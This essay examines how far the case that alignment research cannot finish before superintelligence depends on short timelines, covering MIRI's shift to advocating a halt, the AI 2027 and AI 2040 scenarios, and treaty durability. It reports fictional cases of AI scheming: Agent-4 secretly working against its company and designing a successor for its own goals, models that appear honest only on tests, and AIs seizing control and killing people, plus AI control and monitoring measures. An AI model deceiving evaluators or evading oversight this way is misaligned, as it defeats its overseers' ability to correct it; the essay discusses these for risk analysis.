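# How far the case that alignment cannot be finished in time depends on short timelines to superintelligence

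## The claim that alignment research will not finish in time

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, even when it is capable enough to defeat their attempts to correct it. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI that is substantially better than the best humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, though Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that his company aims to. Many people who want governments to stop the development of the most advanced AI base their case on the claim that researchers will not work out how to align a superintelligence before somebody builds one.

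In arguments about that claim, a timeline is a forecast of when a given AI capability will arrive. It should give probabilities across many years, although people usually quote a single year from it. Takeoff is the period between AI that can automate AI research and superintelligence. A forecaster can expect a long timeline and a fast takeoff (AI research automated in 2045, say, and superintelligence six months later), or a short timeline and a slow takeoff.

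### Why the research has a deadline

Engineers mostly learn by releasing a product, seeing what breaks and repairing it. This might not work with a superintelligence that had the wrong goals, because the system could resist the repair. Its makers would therefore need to know how to align it before they switched it on.

Researchers would also need a way to tell that they had succeeded, and at present they lack one. A company can write down the rules and goals it wants a model to follow and train the model on them, but it cannot then inspect the model to confirm that the training worked. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast told as a story, describes three possibilities for a model that passes its honesty tests: it may be robustly honest, it may be honest only because honesty currently serves some other goal, or it may have learned honesty only on the kinds of question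 that the tests can check. The test results look the same in every case. To tell which is true, researchers would need to read the model's goals from its internal workings, and Kokotajlo and colleagues judged in 2025 that the techniques for doing so were not advanced enough.

### Time needed and time available

The time needed, N, is the number of years of work before researchers could align a superintelligence with justified confidence. The time available, A, is the number of years before somebody builds one if nobody intervenes. The claim is that N is greater than A.

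The claim that alignment research will not finish in time could be true because superintelligence will arrive soon or because the problem will take very long to solve. If researchers need ten years, they fail if superintelligence is three years away and succeed if it is thirty years away. If they need sixty, they fail in both cases, so it doesn't matter which forecast is right. Someone who says there isn't time may therefore be making a claim about chips, budgets and trends in AI performance, or about the depth of a scientific problem, and evidence against one claim may not count against the other.

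Nobody knows how much time alignment research needs (N) or how much is available (A), so the claim should be stated as a probability that N exceeds A. The two are also not independent. If AI systems can do alignment research (usually called automated alignment research), decades of human effort might fit into a few calendar years, which would shorten N. But the same systems would speed up the research that makes AI more capable, which would shorten A. It isn't obvious which would shrink faster.

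### The strategy update of January 2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the clearest institutional statement of the claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started the nonprofit in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It spent most of the next two decades on research and on persuading technical people.

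In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) made policy and public communication its main priorities. It would keep doing technical research, but it had become "more pessimistic that such work will have time to bear fruit" unless policy gave the field more time. It now wanted governments to agree to an enforced international halt to work that advances AI towards superintelligence. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI again doubted that humanity would solve alignment "in time", and placed more hope than before in agreements to brake frontier development "for a very long time".

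The reasons for this claim concern both the time alignment needs and the time available. On the time needed, MIRI wrote that humanity's technical understanding seemed vastly lower than the job probably required, and that most of the field was working on topics other than the core difficulties. MIRI's own record was also discouraging. Nate Soares, one of its leaders, had already written in 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed. Soares and Yudkowsky went further than some of their colleagues, holding that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, but should first find ways to enhance human cognition and leave alignment to the enhanced people. On that view, the time needed, N, includes however long the enhancement takes.

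The institute's staff already had short timelines, and the releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some of them more pessimistic. In autumn 2023 the institute polled most of its researchers on when artificial general intelligence (AGI, a looser term for AI that roughly matches human ability across the board) would arrive. Most predicted less than ten years, and the median answer was nine, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher answered 52.

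With A at around nine years, the claim depends heavily on N. One commenter on the institute's update thought researchers might solve technical alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. By this commenter's count, only ten to twenty people had ever formed original lines of attack on the problem, many of them with similar intellectual backgrounds, so the lack of progress was weak evidence that the problem was intractable. There also tends to be little visible progress before a conceptual breakthrough, as with Einstein's in 1905. If that is right, N and A are about the same size, and the claim is closer to an even bet than to the near-certainty in the update. But the historical cases are a selected sample, because fields that stayed confused tend to be forgotten. Another commenter, who defended the institute's strategy, conceded that they would be "much less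 gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that alignment will not be solved in time.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known picture of a very small A is AI 2027, a story that Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on building AI that is good at AI research and uses each model to produce the next one faster. The story measures this speedup with a multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary progress in algorithms that the company makes in one week. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and the multiplier reaches 4. It is 10 by June and about 50 by September. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from added computing power, which the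 AIs do not accelerate, so a tenfold multiplier speeds up overall progress about fivefold. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman programmer. OpenBrain's safety team cannot keep up. In autumn it finds strong but circumstantial evidence that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

The story then splits over whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending of AI 2027, a committee of company executives and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, and it secretly designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. AI systems take control of the economy and the armed forces, and in mid-2030 they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. The company brings in dozens of outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and goes back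 to models that reason in readable English. It builds a series of safer systems from these models, and in April 2028 it has a superintelligence that is aligned, as far as anyone can tell, only four months after superintelligence arrives in the race ending.

In a note on the slowdown ending, AI 2027 estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need "many years" to do the alignment work of those four months by themselves. The fictional company does it in months because AI systems supply most of the intellectual labour. Both endings therefore have roughly the same A, and humanity survives in the good one because N falls sharply. There is some reason for caution about that fall. AI 2027 does not recommend the slowdown path, and its notes say that this ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult starting point.

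AI 2027 said in a footnote at publication that its scenario was "something like our mode", meaning the most likely single outcome, and that its authors' median date for AGI was somewhat later. In November 2025 they added a more prominent note near the top saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat longer. A forecast with a long tail can have 2027 as its most likely year and still put more than half of its probability on 2028 or later. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman programmer alone. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he explained that the scenario's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has kept revising its forecasts since.

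AI 2027 also gives a wide range for the speed of takeoff. In its scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating every human at everything during 2027. That pace was roughly the median guess, but takeoff could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. If it were five times slower, one year would become five, giving researchers four more years to finish alignment work.

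So the scenario is weak support for any argument that needs superintelligence to arrive specifically in 2027. The institute's claim also did not come from it. The strategy update preceded the scenario by fifteen months, and the institute's researchers had a median estimate for AGI about five years later than the scenario's date for superintelligence.

According to a summary of a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current path does not provide it. His worry is mostly about A, while the institute's is about both A and N, and N accounts for much of it. Both would say that alignment will not be finished in time, but they disagree about how hard the problem is.

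### Whether, when and for how long

People who argue about stopping AI often treat whether to stop, when to stop and for how long as one question. The forecast date of superintelligence matters to each in a different way.

Whether to stop AI development depends on how likely it is that alignment research needs more time than is available, and on how bad failure would be. If the research needs about ten years, moving the forecast for superintelligence from 2028 to 2045 can reverse the answer, but if it needs closer to a century, hardly any forecast under discussion can.

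The date of superintelligence matters most directly to when a halt should begin, since a halt is useless once somebody has built a misaligned superintelligence. If superintelligence is further off, the halt could begin later, allowing more years of benefit from ordinary AI first. But nobody will know the date in advance. One response is to build the ability to stop before deciding to stop. MIRI proposed this as a fallback in case governments would not agree to an immediate halt. They could build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects, and let policymakers decide later whether to use it.

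The length of a halt depends mainly on N. If alignment research continues during the halt, it has to last at least N minus A years. When a forecast of superintelligence moves from three years away to eight, the required halt falls from seven years to two if researchers need ten years. If they need sixty, it falls from 57 years to 52, which would hardly affect a government's planning. MIRI did not give a number of years. The halt it wants would last until humanity's knowledge has "drastically changed" and developers can keep such systems out of the hands of malicious or incautious people.

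There are four main positions on these questions. The institute and its allies want a halt that lasts until its conditions are met, however near or far superintelligence is. Kokotajlo and his co-authors now want a slowdown in which development continues at a deliberately limited pace, delaying superintelligence to about 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes the slowdown as a verified agreement between the United States and China. Others expect AI systems to do enough of the alignment research to finish it even on a short schedule. Some think superintelligence is far enough away that a halt now would be unnecessary, or at least premature.

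## The halt case that names no date

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares put the institute's case to general readers. They want governments to shut down all research that could produce superintelligence, under a treaty that would also monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security site Lawfare, pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time on how soon the technology may appear. They claim only that it will arrive at some point.

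### Foreseeing a technology without dating it

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls from hard calls in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a web page that accompanies their book. Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. When he warned the United States about atomic weapons in 1939, he was right about what was coming, but he couldn't have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Likewise, Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an easy call that superhuman AI would be deadly, but they don't claim to know when it will come.

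The comparison with Szilard makes the halt case look a little stronger than it is. By 1939 physicists had split uranium in the laboratory, so Szilard had experiments to point to. Nobody has a comparable experiment on superintelligence, and critics such as Kraus don't accept that its deadliness is easy to predict. But the point about dates doesn't depend on the comparison.

MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* gives two examples of mistaken forecasts, one too late and one too early. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Fusion power has been "twenty years away" for fifty years. MIRI knows of no formal method for predicting the year superintelligence will arrive. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's measured performance improves with more data and computing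 power, but nobody knows which point on those curves corresponds to human-level ability. Yudkowsky guesses that developers need between zero and two more inventions as important as the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT. MIRI expects the uncertainty to last until superintelligence is imminent or already exists.

The halt case does include a loose range of dates, in which superintelligence in two or five years would be unsurprising and a wait of more than twenty years would be surprising. *The Problem*, an introduction that MIRI first published in February 2025, gives about the same range. MIRI's staff were uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and a wait of two decades would moderately surprise them. Twenty months without superintelligence barely test a range that wide. Yudkowsky thinks that naming particular years is harmful and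 has avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities, but he once conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050.

The institute puts most of its probability within about twenty years, and it needs evidence for that beyond the fact that forecasters are often wrong. Most of the examples on the book's web page show forecasters underestimating the pace of progress. The forecasting site Metaculus moved its estimate for general AI from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033 in the two years after 2021. Forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But forecasters made the opposite error with fusion, and someone who learned only that forecasters are often wrong would spread the probabilities wider in both directions. The institute's better reasons for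 doubting a long wait are that tens of thousands of researchers and engineers now work on the problem, with tens of billions of dollars in funding, and that AI can now do many of the things that researchers once cited to show that superintelligence was far off.

### No fire alarm

The argument that people must act before they know the date is older than the campaign for a halt. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look foolish. A fire alarm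 gets them out of the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected warning signs of AGI, but no event that would work like a fire alarm, because experts would always be able to argue about what the signs meant.

He also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. A scientist who can't see how to do something will call it decades away, and the problem feels much the same whether the true figure is fifty years or two. At a conference where well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that people can rarely make confident predictions about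 timing beyond a year or two. A 2017 survey of AI researchers suggests that they may give little thought to longer predictions. They gave even odds that machines would do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years, but even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply within 44 years.

Yudkowsky was arguing against people who wanted to put off alignment research because AGI was distant. He borrowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's answer that if astronomers knew aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky wanted people to start research, and he did not propose stopping AI development. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) includes a passage in which he wrote that after the next breakthrough researchers still won't know how many more they need, so they must either act anyway or not act.

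The institute now uses nearly the same reasoning to support a halt. But this reasoning shows only that people who wait for certainty about the date will probably act too late, not what they should do. Starting alignment research thirty years early would waste comparatively little, while starting a halt thirty years early could deprive people of thirty years of new medicines and other benefits of better AI. The case for a halt therefore needs other premises.

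### Which premises need a date

The case rests on five claims:

1. Developers will build superintelligence unless somebody stops them.
2. Nobody knows how to align it.
3. Nobody could undo the first serious failure.
4. Superintelligence will arrive before researchers learn how to align it.
5. Governments could make a halt work.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers will build superintelligence because companies are trying to, AI may soon speed up AI research, and no law of physics prevents it. Their argument requires only that developers build it eventually, not soon, although a halt today would make little sense if "eventually" meant the year 2300.

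The claim that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence is about the present, so it doesn't depend on a forecast. Most AI companies would probably accept it. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had no solution for steering a potentially superintelligent AI, and that its techniques at the time would not scale to one.

Whether anybody could undo a serious failure depends on how quickly AI goes from being safe to study to being able to defeat everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to that of a space probe, whose defects often appear only after launch. Kraus objects that they don't make clear why they expect such a sudden change. If abilities grow gradually, engineers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. This disagreement is about takeoff speed and has little to do with when takeoff begins. A slow takeoff that began in 2028 might give researchers more chances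 to learn from mistakes than a fast one that began in 2060.

The claim that governments could make a halt work doesn't require a date for superintelligence either. The institute isn't confident in that claim anyway. It wrote in 2024 that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, and that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. But a halt might become easier or harder over time for other reasons. Yudkowsky has said that a stop becomes harder once businesses everywhere rely on the latest models, which is part of the institute's case against waiting. How long a halt could last also matters. One commenter who favoured controlling AI through the supply of chips guessed that an agreement between America and China would probably hold for a decade but probably not for two. If that is right, a halt would give researchers time to finish alignment only if they needed no more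 than about ten extra years, and the institute's leaders think they need far more.

That leaves the claim that superintelligence will arrive before researchers learn how to align it (N exceeds A). This claim depends on when superintelligence arrives, but only relative to how long alignment takes. Someone who thinks alignment is only moderately hard must have a fairly short timeline to accept it, unlike someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard.

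MIRI thinks alignment is extremely hard, and wrote in *The Problem* that it could easily see the work taking "multiple generations of researchers". It also doubted that money would help much, because very few people can tell a real solution from a bad one, and a large programme would attract many people with reasons to oversell their own. Yudkowsky has gone further, writing that he no longer believes thirty to fifty years of hard work would be enough for civilisation as it stands. On his view, nearly every current forecast for superintelligence leaves too little time to finish alignment.

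Soares, by contrast, has written that alignment is a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, perhaps somewhat trickier than others, and that he is pessimistic because nobody seems to be working on the hard parts. He doesn't expect most people to see the need until it is too late. Enough people working on the hard parts might solve such a problem in a few decades, so his pessimism seems to depend more than Yudkowsky's on when superintelligence arrives.

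Critics have asked what justifies such large values of N. One commenter accepted that alignment was hard, but wanted to know why a hundred times as many researchers would still fail. That would follow if the work had to be done in sequence, so that extra people could not speed it up, or if someone had shown that every plausible approach meets an obstacle that talented people would be unlikely to remove in ten years. The commenter had seen neither argument. They agreed that developers would get only one chance with a superintelligence, but said this had been just as true ten years earlier, when the institute was more hopeful.

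The institute can point to its long record of slow progress and to reasons for thinking that current training methods can't instil goals reliably. Those are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't establish a figure as large as fifty years. The case for a halt may not depend on that figure, though. Another longstanding critic thought the institute was probably overconfident about how hard alignment is, but still put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about a half and considered that more than enough to justify something like a pause.

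### If superintelligence were fifty years away

The book's thesis is narrower than its title. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Both conditions will probably hold if superintelligence arrives in five years, but they may not if it arrives in fifty.

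In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years before. At anything like that pace, the techniques of the 2070s would have little in common with today's. MIRI also accepts that developers may build superintelligence with methods that don't resemble today's language models. The thesis might not apply to a superintelligence built that late.

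However, techniques might improve faster than understanding. Companies will look for better techniques because they are profitable. Understanding of how to align AI depends on people working on it, and the institute thinks that most of the field works on other things. After fifty years of that, AI systems could be far more capable but little better understood than they are now. So a long timeline weakens the thesis only to the extent that researchers use the time to work on alignment.

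MIRI's most confident statements about the danger also include time frames. It wrote that catastrophe will follow if developers build smarter-than-human AI "this decade". It called the odds of aligning a superintelligence extraordinarily low if somebody builds one "in the next decade". Its leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments make no aggressive policy response in the near term. None of these statements covers a superintelligence that arrives in 2075. Someone sure of that date could accept them all and still see no need to halt now, but MIRI would reply that nobody can be sure of it.

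### From research to advocacy

The institute's history gives some indication of what it recommends when it expects more time. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, its senior staff reported that they had come to think short timelines more likely. Investment in AI was rising, and the success of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, suggested that developers needed fewer conceptual breakthroughs than the staff had thought. They still saw a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035.

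They responded by shifting their research towards work that could produce results sooner and that suited systems resembling existing machine learning. They kept some of the new work private, partly to avoid speeding up AGI, and spent less effort on broad outreach. They didn't ask anybody to stop. At the time, they planned to argue that alignment might need a major research effort lasting several years, and that such an effort would be "not too far off from sufficient".

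MIRI then tried to develop new foundations for AI that people could align, as an alternative to standard machine learning methods. Its spending rose from a planned $2.1–2.5 million in 2017 to about $7.4 million in 2020, though some of that went on moving staff during the pandemic. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the push had largely failed. He didn't know whether this was because they carried it out badly, because the domain was hard or because the underlying theory was wrong. They gave up partly because they were moving too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how difficult alignment seemed. But the institute then looked for more promising research, and its list of possible next steps didn't include a campaign for a halt.

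MIRI's leaders became even more pessimistic before they changed course. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". In April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity wasn't going to solve alignment. According to its December 2024 status update, MIRI had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 but began to turn to communications and governance only in 2023.

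For about two years MIRI had largely lost hope in its own research but did not campaign for a halt, for political reasons. It wrote in 2024 that an international agreement had seemed so obviously difficult that, until recently, it had placed much more hope in some technical route. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave the podcast Bankless a long interview, and in March he published an article in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The public response surprised MIRI. That spring well-known scientists and the heads of the leading companies also signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had thought governments were very unlikely to adopt a moratorium, and had assumed it had no popular support, until friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to the idea.

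Shorter timelines explain less of the change than failed research and the political opening do. The institute reported shorter timelines in 2017 and kept doing research, and its timelines were already short when ChatGPT appeared. The expected date of AGI also seems to have changed less than the estimated time needed for alignment. If "medium-to-high" in 2017 meant roughly even odds or better, the median then was around 2035 or later. In 2023 it was about 2032. This comparison is rough because the two figures may rest on different definitions of AGI. The estimated time needed for alignment went from a major effort of several years to several generations of researchers.

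Timelines still mattered, though. Soares judged in 2020 that research was too slow for a particular deadline, and if he had expected AGI in 2080 he might have persisted with the same project, or at least taken longer to abandon it. The 2024 accounts come from an organisation that was explaining a new strategy to its supporters, and they might have made the change look tidier than it was. But the documents from 2017 and 2020 predate the change, and they agree with the later accounts.

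Lisa Thiergart, who worked at the institute, recorded her dissent from the new priorities in the 2024 update. She accepted that a push on policy and communications could help in the short term, but thought the institute's greater advantage over the longer term was in research, especially research to support regulation and safety standards. Her dissent didn't depend on a different forecast.

### Smarter researchers

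If several decades of work by today's researchers wouldn't be enough, a halt needs a purpose beyond giving them more time. In 2023, the day after the TIME article appeared, Patel asked Yudkowsky whether there was a plan for solving alignment if people waited a few years. Yudkowsky answered that it would not be solved in a few years, and that he hoped instead for ways to make people more intelligent. If he could dictate the laws, the ban on AI would exempt systems that were only for biology and not trained on internet text, so that they could help with this work. He doubted that there would be time for genetically engineered humans.

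Yudkowsky considers this safer than building a very intelligent AI because it starts from a human mind, and many humans already have the kindness he would want. But he also saw dangers in it, since breeding or selecting for one trait usually changes others, and humans made far nicer than anyone has ever been might turn out strange. The other possibilities he listed included training people with brain scanners to notice their own rationalising, and uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. He called all of these Hail Mary passes.

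Soares's reason concerns how a halt would end. MIRI notes that regulators may struggle to tell when it has become safe to resume work on AI. Soares therefore proposed that researchers give up building AGI from scratch and pursue human enhancement or uploading, where the risks would be much lower and it would be much clearer whether the project had succeeded. Regulators would not have to judge whether a theory of alignment was correct, at least until the enhanced people had produced one.

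How long enhancement would take is uncertain. One commenter on the institute's 2024 update expected it to need decades or generations of repeated embryo selection, and doubted that gene editing could work in time because thousands of genes each have a small effect on intelligence. Another replied that geneticists already know enough variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about thirty points. Even if that is right, a child conceived in 2026 would be twenty-five in the early 2050s. On the institute's nine-year median, superintelligence would arrive long before the child finished school. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but the second commenter expected much smaller gains from it. Some people who accept the general plan reject uploading. They argue that whoever owned the server would have total power over the uploaded person, or that uploads could recreate the problem by copying themselves and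 thinking faster than everyone else.

Enhancement therefore makes the case for a halt depend on how soon superintelligence would arrive, which isn't apparent from the five claims. If superintelligence is ten years away, enhanced researchers could contribute only if a halt lasted for decades, but if it is fifty years away, they might contribute without any halt.

### Arrival within a lifetime

In November 2025, a blogger on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk, tried to remove dates from the argument. The blogger wrote that it matters only whether superintelligence arrives in one's own lifetime or the lifetimes of people one cares about, in practice before 2080, and not whether it takes five years or twenty. On this view, the danger would be the same if progress stalled for ten years and then resumed, because nobody knows how to make something smarter than humans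 that isn't also a threat to them, a problem people can start working on today.

A case for halting that names no date is a good answer to someone who thinks the problem belongs to a later century, but it is less helpful in deciding what to do. One person replied that the date matters a great deal again once you accept that superintelligence is the most important problem, because researchers have to know what kind of AI they must align and how long they have. Someone else said that if superintelligence is far enough away, people could enhance human intelligence first and let the enhanced people solve alignment. A third objected to delay because more than a million people die every week, and some of them might have lived if advanced AI had arrived sooner.

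The blogger agreed that the argument was only a first approximation and that dates matter for most technical work. It was partly meant to persuade lay people, who tended to disbelieve any forecast of a few years but accepted that superintelligence would probably come within their lifetimes. The argument is probably sound for that purpose, and it supports the claim that developers will build superintelligence unless somebody stops them, but not the claim that they will do so before researchers learn how to align it. If alignment takes fifteen years and superintelligence arrives in 2079, researchers would have decades to spare.

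The proposal to control AI through the supply of chips shows how much a forecast can change a plan. It assumed that the world had until at least 2035, and it included large prizes for alignment research, paid time for a thousand leading AI scientists to study the problem, and a patient effort to persuade the American and Chinese governments. After a week or so of new AI results, the commenter who proposed it became convinced that AGI was most likely five to fifteen years away. The commenter still endorsed these measures but wanted them pursued much faster and more aggressively, and wrote that it was time to "pull the fire alarm".

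## The case for delaying superintelligence to about 2040

Unlike the institute, Kokotajlo and his colleagues start from a date. In July 2026 they published a second scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing, but in the scenario they agree to slow down and it arrives in 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, and thinks it plausible enough to aim for, but does not present it as a forecast. *AI 2040* has six named authors: Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Larsen told Axios that they wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

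Plan A depends on estimates of when superintelligence would arrive without a deal, how long a deal would hold, and how much alignment research AI systems could do in that time. If any of these estimates is badly wrong, a different plan might be better.

### From the deal to superintelligence

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and did some of the writing for Plan A, explained the plan's steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking only for himself. In the late 2020s, the American government realises that it can't control AI development while racing China, and that China would carry on if America slowed down alone, so it proposes joint regulation. China agrees because it has similar fears and, as it is losing the race, would prefer an enforced tie.

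Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both cheat as much as they can. Few companies design advanced chips and few factories make them, and nearly all are in America, China or countries under their influence. The two governments license the buyers of new chips, use sales records to trace the chips already sold, and move them into data centres open to the other side's inspectors. The group estimates the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Some of the monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop.

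The governments then set a ceiling on how capable AI may be, and raise it together. Companies go on training and selling models below the ceiling. In Lifland's account of the timetable, AI reaches the level of top human experts about five years after the deal begins. Development pauses there, and superintelligence follows only once researchers have very high confidence that they can align it. In the scenario this takes another five years. (Alexander writes that the expert-level systems would work on alignment for about ten years, which doesn't fit his own dates, so the timetable is rather loose.)

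The expert-level systems may not be fully aligned themselves, so Plan A relies mainly on control, which means limiting what an AI could do even if it wanted to cause harm. The AIs work inside secured data centres, other AIs and people monitor them, and testers keep trying to defeat the safeguards. The group accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so it wants a pause at expert level.

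During the pause, AIs do most of the alignment research. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, developers first use better data, redesigned training and research on the models' internal workings to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though not certain to be so in every situation. They then deploy vast numbers of these AIs, possibly thinking much faster than humans, to design systems that people can understand or even prove safe. Alexander writes of tens of billions of researcher-years. If the work is of the right kind, even an N of several centuries for human researchers would shrink to a few calendar years.

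In Alexander's scenario, governments give expert-level AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons around 2040, when people are very certain that the AIs are aligned. Humans continue to decide ordinary policy. The AIs develop superintelligence soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story. He sees little danger in waiting once aligned AIs can prevent wars and broken treaties, and he would give them until 2100 if they said they needed it. So the deadline that matters in his version is for making expert-level AIs trustworthy, and superintelligence could come much later.

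Plan A also allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks people will not solve these problems in time. An *AI 2040* co-author agreed, in a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI risk, that it might be very difficult to make AIs philosophically competent enough to finish the job, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. If the AIs are excellent engineers but poor judges of what an aligned system would be, five years of their work might not bring the end of the pause much closer.

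### The five plans

The group compares Plan A with four alternatives. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, gives each a line or so:

- **Plan A:** America and China agree to a verified slowdown.
- **Plan B:** America tries to sabotage Chinese and other rival projects to gain time.
- **Plan C:** The leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals to make its systems safer, roughly as in AI 2027.
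- **Plan D:** Developers race to superintelligence, which Zvi thinks is mostly what they are doing now.
- **Plan S:** Governments shut down the development of more capable AI.

Lifland thinks Plan S is much better than B, C or D, but worse than A. Another of the six was less sure, and told a critic that the team had included Plan S because it was a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. The people in this dispute over A and S therefore agree that the present race is very dangerous and that America and China need to reach an agreement.

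People use "Plan S" to mean halts of different lengths. According to Lifland, the team behind Plan A most favors a halt of at least three to five years, after which developers would move towards expert-level AI and then superintelligence much more slowly than under Plan A. The institute's halt could last for generations. A good argument against a fifty-year halt may not apply to a five-year one.

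### Why not go more slowly

Alexander gives four reasons for not taking too long, and the biggest is that the deal would probably collapse. START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander thinks that if governments did nothing with an AI deal for fifty years, the race would probably start again, so they should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

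He also worries about the 1.5% of chips that inspectors would miss. The group calculates that if China hid that many and used them to train a military AI, it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. According to a reply in the authors' voice under Zvi's post on LessWrong, a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of secretly reaching expert-level AI before 2040. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might gain from cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would have slowed America down. That is a good reason to expect more cheating than the low chance of success would suggest, but it doesn't make the secret project more likely to succeed.

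Another problem is that chips and algorithms keep improving. An AI that needs a data centre the size of a city today might later need only the computers in a university department, and inspectors couldn't find every project of that size. Governments could slow this down with modest measures, but Alexander thinks stopping it might take authoritarian ones or a general slowdown of the economy. He expects the problem to become pressing within a few decades.

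Some people who want a stricter halt take this point further than he does. One commenter expected researchers to discover and publish an algorithm that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading new ideas about AI. A Plan A author replied that limiting what researchers can say would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Both concerns are real. If cheaper training is the main threat, chip controls can support a halt for only so long, and a halt of several decades might also have to restrict the spread of ideas.

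Alexander's last reason, which isn't in the main text of Plan A, is that advanced AI could help to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters. More time for alignment research lowers the risk from AI, but each year of delay is another year of exposure to these other risks. Alexander guesses that an extra year of delay will start to do more harm than good in decades, not centuries.

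These reasons mostly depend on how long the deal has been in place, so they would apply almost as well to a halt that began in 2045 as to one that began in 2029. They help show how long a halt can last, but not whether or when governments need one.

### How long a deal might last

Lifland puts the first of these dangers, that the deal will dissolve or become much less effective, at 35–40% within five years, split about evenly between the two outcomes. He says the estimate is highly uncertain.

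His estimate covers only five years. The simplest way to extend it is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the chance of surviving five years is *s*, the chance of surviving *T* years is *s* to the power *T*/5. Lifland's figures make *s* 60–65%, or a risk of about 8–10% a year.

| Years the deal must last | Chance that it survives |
|---|---|
| 5 | 60–65% |
| 10 | 36–42% |
| 20 | 13–18% |
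| 30 | 5–8% |
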